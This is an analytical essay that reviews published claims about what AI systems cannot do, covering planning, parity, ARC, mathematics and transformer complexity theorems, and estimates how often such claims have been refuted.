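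Part of the broader claim has held up. In *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling objects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one pushing task and 98% on another, but 8% on a task with a cracker box and a suction gripper. In the stage that measured its actions, it scored 0% on the second pushing task, even when the testers gave it extra information about the objects. GPT-5.5 can process images, so its failures are harder for LeCun's critics to explain than a text-only model's would be. It appears that models can often say what will happen when an object moves without being able to move it.

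Tests of physical sense can also underestimate what models know. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) asked eight models which action a robot should perform on various objects. The right answer was "push" for eight of the objects, but the models gave it only once in 64 attempts, and always answering "pull" would have scored higher overall than every model. The researchers had meant the question to be about parts such as buttons, but the outputs showed that the models were explaining how to pick the object up, which is a reasonable thing for a robot to do with a camera. When a new prompt named the part, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini both answered "push" for all eight objects.

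### Planning

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University tested planning mainly with Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time into specified stacks. Their first paper was *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced a working plan for about 12% of problems on average across several domains. GPT-4 solved around a third of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. Because the logic of the puzzle was unchanged, they concluded that GPT-4 was recalling familiar plans rather than working them out.

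"Still" in the first title implies that the claim is about models at the time of writing, and Kambhampati wrote in later papers that language models cannot plan "by themselves", which leaves room for systems that combine them with other software. Newport's popular version, *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, had neither qualification. He wrote that true planning is not something models like GPT-4 "will ever be able to do", however large they become or intensely people train them. His reason was that information passes through the network once, in one direction, so the model cannot go back and try alternatives.

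That is true of a single pass, but a language model makes one pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and it reads everything it has written so far. It can write down an idea, identify a problem and try another. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to do this at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1 within days. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the ones with unrelated names, but only about 24% of a set that needed longer plans. They called it a "large reasoning model", which kept the old claim about language models true but made it much less interesting.

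*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the usual benchmark. The models used no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best specialised planning program solved 234 when given half an hour per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

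Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only to 231, while GPT-4.1's fell to zero. In four of the domains, Gemini's written reasoning identified the puzzle despite the changed names, so memory may have helped. But it never identified the other four, and there it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step have refuted "language models can't plan" as a claim about behaviour. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, but specialised programs are still far better at finding the shortest one. These programs also run in seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language models need a cluster of expensive chips. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) takes it as proven that models can plan, and examines how good their plans are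 and where they break down.

### Long calculations

Two other papers made a related claim, that language models fail when a problem takes too many steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, but hardly any when multiplying two four-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on a huge number of smaller multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. They explained this by proposing that the model matches pieces of the problem to pieces of calculations from its training data.

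Dziri and colleagues also argued more generally that accuracy can fall off quickly as calculations get longer, because errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the answer, a calculation of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, one of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Accuracy does not have to fall this quickly, because a model that checks its work can catch its mistakes, and a small improvement in each step has a large effect on long calculations. At 99.9% per step, the 500-step calculation succeeds about 61% of the time.

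A year later, Yejin Choi, who co-wrote the paper, helped to show that the multiplication result depended on training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained a model with the working written out, then gradually removed the working. The smallest version of GPT-2, which is over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no visible working. Deng also reported that o1 could multiply nine-digit numbers fairly well, but not twenty-digit ones. With a calculator or a line of code, any current chatbot can do either. The claim is partly refuted, since models can multiply large numbers, but without tools they, like people, get worse as the numbers grow.

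Apple's researchers made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on larger ones. Just before the collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

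The paper acknowledges that puzzles test only a narrow slice of reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded from the results, without that reservation, that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond their training data (*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Communications of the ACM).

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, appeared within days and made two main objections. First, writing out every move for a tall tower takes more text than the models could produce, and some of the models' outputs gave this as the reason for stopping. Second, in a puzzle about getting people across a river, the boat was too small for any solution to exist with six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that had no solution.

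The second objection is correct, but the first explains only part of the result. If a move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs some 330,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000, but one with eight discs needs only about 2,600. Lawsen later wrote that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests. When the river crossings were solvable, the models handled more than a hundred pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

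*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) soon overcame the Tower of Hanoi limit. It split the 20-disc puzzle into single moves, had several copies of a small model vote on each one, and got all 1,048,575 right. Voting works because it makes an error at any one step very unlikely. People designed the split, so the model arguably did not solve the puzzle alone. But in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps with no help, which is longer than the solution for ten discs. Apple's claim is partly refuted. The river-crossing result came from a flawed test, and the Tower of Hanoi result was real but applied only to the models of early 2025, used in one way.

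### Facts that models learn in only one direction

The claim that has lasted best is also one of the narrowest. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". They made up facts about invented people, such as the title of a composer's work, and trained models on sentences that gave the person's name first. The models could then name the composer's work, but when asked who wrote it, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers found the same thing with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

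Berglund and colleagues said that if "A is B" appears in the prompt, models work out the reverse without trouble. Models struggle only with facts they have to recall from training. Learning to predict the next word teaches a model to get from the composer to the work, but doesn't require it to get from the work to the composer. Retellings often turned this finding into a claim that language models cannot do simple logic.

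*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that training models on text in both directions largely fixed the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to recall it in the other. A chatbot with a search engine can also look the answer up, and well-known facts appear in both orders in the training text, so users now seldom notice the problem. The original finding still stands, because it was about ordinary training on facts in one order.

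### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on earlier ones should help little. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. That claim covered only the techniques of the time, but by 2024 he was also arguing publicly that larger language models alone would not be enough.

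Chollet was right for five years. GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, solved about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included ARC's public practice puzzles in its training, as the rules allowed. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said o3 was doing something different from earlier language models. He also predicted that it would do badly on his next test.

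That was correct as well. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. At least two people in a test group had solved each of its puzzles, but the released version of o3 got about 3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. At launch, people could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. Scores rose on both earlier versions, so the March scores are a poor guide to what models can do in December.

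Chollet's claim about existing techniques was true when he made it. His stronger claim about language models has been refuted, unless reasoning models count as a different kind of thing, as he said for a while. His third claim, which is harder to refute, is that people can still invent tasks that are easy for most humans and hard for AI, and that human-level AI will have arrived when they no longer can. This is testable, though each test requires a new benchmark. The claim has held up twice so far, for a shorter time on the second benchmark.

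Language models disproved the planning and multiplication claims and beat the first ARC test between September and December 2024, largely because of one change in training. The three papers had given different reasons for expecting models to get stuck, but counting these as three separate failures of prediction probably overstates the evidence. It would be more accurate to say that many people made the same mistake of judging what models could do from what they could do when they answered immediately.

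### Original mathematics

Doubts about whether machines can originate anything go back at least to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do what people knew how to order it to do. LeCun made a similar claim about language models on the *Big Technology Podcast* in March 2025. He said they might come to feel like having someone with a PhD at hand, but would really be systems with a huge memory that could not invent solutions to new problems.

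There was already some evidence against this. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reported a better answer than anyone had found to one version of an old problem about sets of points. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had a language model propose millions of short programs, kept the ones that scored best and asked the model to improve them. But the model needed an automatic scorer and an enormous number of attempts, so it could be argued that the invention came from the search rather than the model. Another episode, in October 2025, also seemed to support LeCun. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions he hadn't known about. That was useful,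 but it was also what one would expect from a system with a huge memory.

A year later this had changed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes two of them, a method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used in most digital sound and images, and a method for multiplying very large whole numbers. The best known methods for both had taken a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input, and the new ones take very slightly fewer. David Harvey, who helped find the *n* log *n* method for multiplication in 2019, noted that most experts had believed it was the best possible.

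In November, OpenAI went further with the Fourier transform and proved the minimum number of steps it takes in the standard model of such calculations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) gives this minimum as about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For an input of a million numbers, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving over the FFT would be roughly fourfold if everything else were equal. A computer has checked the proof line by line. In the same month, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

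These results are hard to describe as retrieval, because there was nothing to retrieve. They are also hard to credit to people. Also in November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and explained those ideas.

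So the claim that language models cannot produce original mathematics is refuted. It is hard to say which change was responsible, because models became larger, reasoned for longer and had more reinforcement learning at the same time. These results do not refute a more careful version of the claim. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that great scientists stand out by asking questions that nobody else has thought of, and that models trained to answer well would not learn to do this. The Riemann hypothesis, the Fourier transform and the network problem were questions that people had asked first. Wolf's claim is about behaviour, so it can be tested, but finding out whether a machine's question was a good one would take years.

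## Which claims about limits have held?

The mathematical limits on transformers, like the reversal curse, have held because they are narrow claims. Each theorem applies to a particular kind of machine with fixed resources, such as a set number of layers or of steps before answering. Like the perceptron theorems of 1969, these results will stay true, but engineers can make them irrelevant by building a machine that doesn't meet their assumptions.

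### Parity in a single pass

A transformer processes its whole input at once through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 had 96, whether the prompt was ten words long or a thousand. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions through units called attention heads.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, asked whether a self-attention network can compute the parity of a string of bits, the odd-or-even question from the perceptron theorems. His strongest result assumes "hard" attention, in which each head reads only the position that scores highest for it. For example, suppose a model has one layer and two heads, and one head reads the first 1 in the string while the other reads the last 0. In the string 101101, which has four 1s and therefore even parity, they read positions 1 and 5. Changing the third bit gives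 100101, which has three 1s and therefore odd parity, but the heads still read the same bits in positions 1 and 5. The model gives the same answer to both strings, so it must be wrong about one of them.

The general proof is harder because a bigger model reads more bits, and where its later heads attend can depend on the output of earlier ones. Hahn showed that one can always set a small share of the bits so that they receive nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. Parity depends on every bit, so a model with a fixed number of layers and heads will fail on long enough strings.

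Real transformers use "soft" attention, which averages over many positions. Hahn proved only that, in these models, the influence of any one bit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* in a string of *n* bits, so the model becomes less confident as strings get longer. This did not rule out correct answers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) designed by hand a transformer with two layers and two heads that gets parity right in one pass for strings of any length. The first layer averages the bits to find the share of 1s (4/6 for 101101) and converts this into a count, and the second checks whether the count is odd or even. The model's confidence shrinks as Hahn predicted, but they fixed this with a form of layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers already have.

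A transformer can compute parity in one pass, but trained transformers still do not learn to. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, so the models saw each one hundreds of times, but they got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. Changing any bit changes the parity, and a network this sensitive to its input is also very sensitive to its weights. Few settings of the weights work, and small changes to those settings make them fail, so training rarely finds them. The limit has held in practice, but for a different reason from the one in the original proof.

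### What one pass can do in general

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a broader limit that also applies to soft attention. Its main assumption is that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, with roughly as many digits as it takes to write down the length of the input. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC<sup>0</sup>.

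A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if a shallow circuit of counting gates can solve it. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers must stay fixed.

Parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>, which is why this theorem does not rule it out. For 101101, six gates can check at the same time whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to six. The first four gates turn on. The next layer alternately adds and subtracts their outputs, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the parity is even. For 100101 only three gates turn on, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, so it is odd. (Chiang and Cholak trace this design to Rumelhart and colleagues in the 1980s.)

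Parallel computation helps less when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, someone who wants to know the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements will probably work through the list one instruction at a time. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no circuit of fixed depth can find the final order for lists of every length. Under similar assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a language model cannot solve systems of linear equations or plan in a single pass. Newport thought language models would never plan because information goes through the network only once. His reasoning was therefore reasonable for a single pass.

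The theorem looks solid. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to models with far more precision than anyone would use. But Merrill and Sabharwal attached two caveats. The limit applies only to long enough inputs, so a real model may still handle short ones. The proof also doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output, as a chatbot does for every word it writes.

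### What changes when the model writes out its steps

If the model may write symbols before it answers, it can go through the string from left to right and write down the parity so far, with 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second string | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
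| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last symbol the model writes is its answer, which is now right for both strings. Each step only has to combine the parity so far with the next bit, which is the staircase-light problem that a network with one hidden unit can solve. Even a model with hard attention can do this. The network is the same, but the number of consecutive steps it takes now grows with the input, and Hahn's proof depended on that number staying fixed.

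The same holds well beyond parity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain that a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another, but that writing *T* intermediate symbols raises the limit to *T*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add for an input of length *n*:

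- About log *n* steps, or ten for an input of a thousand symbols, add very little.
- A number of steps proportional to *n* is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do while reading the input once. This includes parity and the five cups.
- If the number of steps can grow like *n*<sup>2</sup>, *n*<sup>3</sup> or any other fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as practical for an ordinary computer.

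Writing out intermediate steps also makes parity easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a version of parity in a single training update if its training includes the correct intermediate parities, whereas without them it needs a great many updates. Models can also take more steps without putting them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews designs that do this by running the same layers repeatedly before producing any text.

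Experiments mostly agree with the theory. With reasoning switched off, none of the five language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested could reliably find the parity of 128 bits. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of their tasks at that length, including parity. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers. The models got every length right when they wrote out their steps, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps just before the answer. The researchers also erased the reasoning of larger models on two sets of competition-style maths problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is weaker support for the theorem, because nobody knows how many of those problems a model could solve in one pass.

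### How many steps does a model need?

When a model can write out any number of intermediate steps, the useful limits are on how many it needs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hard-attention transformer needs a number of steps proportional to the length of a string to compute its parity, so the method in the table is about as short as possible. The paper finds the same for multiplication and for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. In its experiments, trained transformers handled strings of up to 500 bits if they wrote down at least every third parity, and did much worse if they wrote only dots instead.

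Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, used a different simplified model, which limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. They proved that, in this model, three tasks need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, including deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote roughly that much on all three, and language models did much worse when they had less room to write. But a language model may write more than it needs to. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learn to compare the numbers of 1s and 0s in a single pass, even on strings eight times longer than those in training. Results also depend on the simplified model chosen, since parity needs many steps under hard attention but is easy in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. Altabaa and colleagues compared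 seven simplified models and found that none matched what real transformers could do, though predictions that a task would be hard were right more often than predictions that it would be easy.

The newest and most general result is a proof about how many steps a transformer may write before answering. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that a transformer already allowed at least *n* steps for an input of *n* symbols can solve additional problems if it is allowed even slightly more. Some problems can be solved in *n*<sup>2.1</sup> steps but not in *n*<sup>2</sup>. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify any that people care about. No fixed budget of this kind is therefore enough for every problem, though a larger budget always lets the transformer solve some new ones.

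Chain of thought got past a limit by changing a resource that the limit assumed was fixed. But a limit can also fail while its resources stay the same, or persist after its proof has stopped applying, and parity shows both. Chiang and Cholak got past the expected limit on soft attention by finding a better design, without adding layers or steps. Trained models still fail at parity in one pass, although no theorem implies that they must. The theorems also didn't show how easy it would be to change the resource. Letting a model write before it answers took more time and electricity, but no new network.

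### Limits that no method removes

A few limits apply to every machine, however much time and memory it has. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, *H*, existed, a programmer could write a second program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D* itself and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *D* would run forever if *H* predicted that it would stop, and stop if *H* predicted that it would run forever. Either way *H* would be wrong about *D*, so *H* cannot exist. Problems of this kind are called "undecidable". *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with unlimited steps can do anything that Turing's idealised computer can do. It can do no more than that, so it has the same limit.

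Other problems are solvable but may take far too long. Many scheduling and routing problems belong to a large family known as NP-hard. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the number of reasoning steps needed to solve NP-hard problems must grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length, unless P = NP, which most experts doubt.

Missing information is an equally firm limit. Suppose two people share a secret list of random numbers as long as their message, and the sender adds one number to each letter. The coded text then fits every possible message of that length equally well. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the original from the coded text alone, so the limit applies to any future AI.

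These limits offer little protection against dangerous uses of AI, because they mostly concern the worst case. Turing's argument can be adapted to show that no program can find every security flaw in every other program without raising false alarms, but an attacker needs only one flaw in one program. Planning in general is NP-hard, yet models already write good plans for puzzles with hundreds of blocks. People can also get around proofs that a code is secure. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had used some of their number lists twice, and a thief can often trick somebody into handing over a password instead of guessing it.

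Most of the dangers that AI developers test for are things people have already done, such as breaking into a company's network or making a nerve agent. No theorem can rule these out, and the necessary information must exist somewhere. The most likely exception is a truly novel weapon. Nobody can work out from existing texts alone exactly how a new pathogen would spread, so somebody would have to do experiments. That need is an obstacle only while the model has no access to a laboratory or to a person who works in one.

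### Limits that still hold in practice

Some limits have no proof behind them but still fit the evidence, and skilled movement is probably the clearest example. GPT-5.5's failures at handling objects on IMBench are some evidence for this limit, though they come from a single general-purpose model, and robots do much better on movements they have been trained to make. Still, no robot can yet walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and do whatever a ten-year-old could do there. A likely reason is that the web has a vast record of what people write but nothing comparable for what their hands feel and do. If so, the limit may weaken as robots and simulations produce more of this data.

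The claim that AI cannot learn from few examples is harder to judge. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard about a hundred million by the age of ten. By LeCun's figure, a large model trains on more than 30,000 times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things, and because a trained model can pick up a new task from very few examples in its prompt. Altabaa and colleagues gave the models they tested three. Still, the leading models did very badly at first on Chollet's video games, though that result may already be out of date. The claim that models need far more training data than people do has held up better. For most purposes developers can pay for the data, so the limit matters mainly for skills that few people have and nobody has written down.

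Reliability over very long tasks depends a lot on whether anything checks the work. Errors need not build up when there is a check, such as the voting on Tower of Hanoi moves, but the warning from Dziri and colleagues about accumulating errors has held up better where there is none. Even with reasoning on, GPT-5 could not reliably add two long binary numbers in tests by Altabaa and colleagues, where one wrong digit spoiled the answer. This was partly because it ran out of room to write. It also had no calculator, and newer models may well do better. A wrong sum is easy to spot, but in a task such as managing a building project for a year, a mistake in the first month may not show until the tenth, and nobody can rerun the year to see whether the model would make it again. Claims that AI is unreliable at work like this are plausible, but there is not yet much evidence either way.

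## How often do such claims fail, once we allow for the ones we remember?

Counting how often claims that AI "cannot" do something turn out to be false requires rules for which claims to include. Three seem reasonable. The claim should have an author and a date. It should name a method and a task that somebody could test. And it should be that the method cannot do the task, not only that it does not do it yet.

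The last rule excludes many claims. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that even the strongest language models "still can't compete" with top human forecasters on questions about politics or society. A year later, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, and de Neufville judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters had come close to human performance. His earlier claim was probably true when he made it, so the later results don't refute it. The same is true of the first Arizona State paper on planning, Chollet's 2019 remark about existing techniques, and the low scores on SCAN. The rule about methods and tasks excludes Turing's theorem, which covers every program, and claims about meaning or the mind that no test of performance could settle.

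Sixteen of the claims in the last three sections are left.

| Year | Claim | Status | Years to refutation | Cause, or way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Digital computers can play chess only to a small extent (Dreyfus) | Refuted 1997 | 32 | Faster computers and search |
| 1965 | Digital computers can't translate, guess riddles or recognise distorted patterns (Dreyfus) | Refuted by about 2023 | About 58 | Neural networks trained on a lot of data |
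| 1969 | Perceptrons with small detectors can't compute parity or connectedness (Minsky and Papert) | Proved | – | Way around: hidden layers |
| 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons leads nowhere (Minsky and Papert) | Borderline; refuted 1985 | 16 | New training procedure |
| 1988 | A system given only a verb's sound can't get both "rang" and "wrung" right (Pinker and Prince) | Proved | – | Way around: more information |
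| 2019 | Hard-attention transformers can't compute parity in one pass (Hahn) | Proved | – | Way around: written steps |
| 2020 | Models trained only on text will fail a sensitive enough test (Bender and Koller) | Disputed since 2023 | 3 | Larger models, perhaps with other data |
| 2022 | Transformers can't solve problems outside TC<sup>0</sup> in one pass (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Proved | – | Way around: written steps |
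| 2022 | Models trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | Refuted 2023 | 1 | Larger models |
| 2023 | Models trained on a fact in one order don't learn the reverse (Berglund and colleagues) | Stands | – | Way around: training in both directions |
| 2023 | Language models can't do long multiplications (Dziri and colleagues) | Borderline; partly refuted 2024 | 1 | Different training |
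| 2024 | Language models will never plan (Newport) | Refuted 2024 | Under 1 | Training to reason step by step |
| 2024 | Larger language models alone won't solve ARC (Chollet) | Disputed since 2024 | Under 1 | Training to reason step by step |
| 2025 | Language models can't invent solutions to new problems (LeCun) | Refuted 2026 | 1.5 | Several changes at once |
| 2025 | Reasoning models can't solve long puzzles (Apple) | Borderline; partly refuted 2025 | Under 1 | Fairer tests, and splitting the task |
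| 2025 | Models trained to answer well won't ask original questions (Wolf) | Open | – | – |

Three of these entries are borderline, because Minsky and Papert named no task that layered networks could not do, and the papers on multiplication and long puzzles mostly reported test results. The dates also involve judgement. The chess claim is counted as lasting 32 years because a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but it would be two years if beating Dreyfus was enough.

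Nobody will refute the four theorems, so the other twelve claims are more informative. On a strict reading, five of nine claims fail, or 56%. This reading leaves out the borderline claims and counts a claim as refuted only if the system that did the task clearly used the method named. Bender and Koller can reply that chatbots learned from more than text, and Chollet can reply that o3 was more than a larger language model. Newport can't make a similar reply, because he ruled out more intensive training as well as larger models. On a lenient reading, which includes the borderline claims and counts partial and disputed refutations, ten of twelve fail, or 83%. Including the four theorems would lower the two figures to 38% and 63%, but the figures would then depend on how many theorems we chose to include.

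The percentages look more precise than they are. Even if the nine claims were a random sample, five failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 20% to 85%. The claims also aren't independent. Dreyfus made two of them in one table, LeCun made another two, and Newport's and Chollet's claims both failed because of the same change in training.

### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

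Counting the unrefuted claims as successes would understate the failure rate if any of them later fail. Wolf's, for example, is less than two years old. Statisticians call such observations "censored", meaning that we know how long a claim has lasted so far but not how long it will last.

Censoring also distorts the column of years. A claim from 2022 that takes ten years to fail can't appear among the refuted ones until 2032, so the recent claims listed are only those that failed quickly. Dreyfus's claims took decades to fail and the recent ones took a year or two, but that difference doesn't show that refutation has become dozens of times faster.

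Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so they count the years each patient was followed as well as the deaths. On the strict reading, the nine claims stood unrefuted for a combined 87 years before 2020, and one failed in that time. Since 2020 they have stood for a combined total of about 20 years, and four have failed, which is one failure for every five years. At that rate, a new claim would have nearly a one in five chance of failing within a year and a slightly better than even chance of failing within four. Both rates are rough, because the earlier one depends on two claims by one man and the later one on four refutations, but the difference between them is probably too large to be just chance.

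### Which claims do people remember?

These calculations assume that the claims in the table are typical, which they probably aren't. They are in the table because people still argue about them, and a claim that a machine has disproved makes a better story than one that still holds. Somebody in 1990 may well have named a task that neural networks would never do and been right so far, but nobody has had a reason to look up that claim.

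The size of this bias is unknown. If people are twice as likely to remember a claim once it has been refuted, we should halve the number of refuted claims in the table before calculating the failure rate. The strict rate then falls from 56% to 38% and the lenient one from 83% to 71%. If people are five times as likely to remember refuted claims, the rates are 20% and 50%. Our best estimate from the table is therefore that between 20% and 71% of unproved claims of this kind have failed so far. That share can only rise, because a claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time but has no date on which it is confirmed.

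Vague claims bias the record in the other direction, because they are hard to refute. LeCun's view that language models will not lead to real intelligence didn't qualify for this report's table, since he could always say that a new system is not really intelligent. His remark about the object resting on a table did qualify, and it failed within about a year. People who make specific claims therefore end up with worse records than people who don't, even if their judgement is no worse.

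Selection can also make optimists look unreliable. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects forecasts of human-level AI and similar developments, and, as its name suggests, marks every settled one as false. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Someone relying on these two collections would conclude that AI nearly always falls short of what people expect.

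### Forecasts that people made before they knew the answer

A better approach is to score every question in a set written in advance, as forecasting tournaments do. Their questions are usually about when AI will do something rather than whether it ever can, so they don't measure how often claims that AI cannot do something are wrong. But forecasters make the same kind of judgement as the people in the table, by looking at what current systems fail at and guessing how long that will last.

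In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on two AI tests, MATH (competition math problems) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH a year later, but it scored 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's contests up to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) systematically underestimated progress on such tests, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts underestimated it by more, so it is unclear which group did worse.

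The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a more careful comparison. Its 169 participants gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had been settled. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests or in a competition.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
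|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

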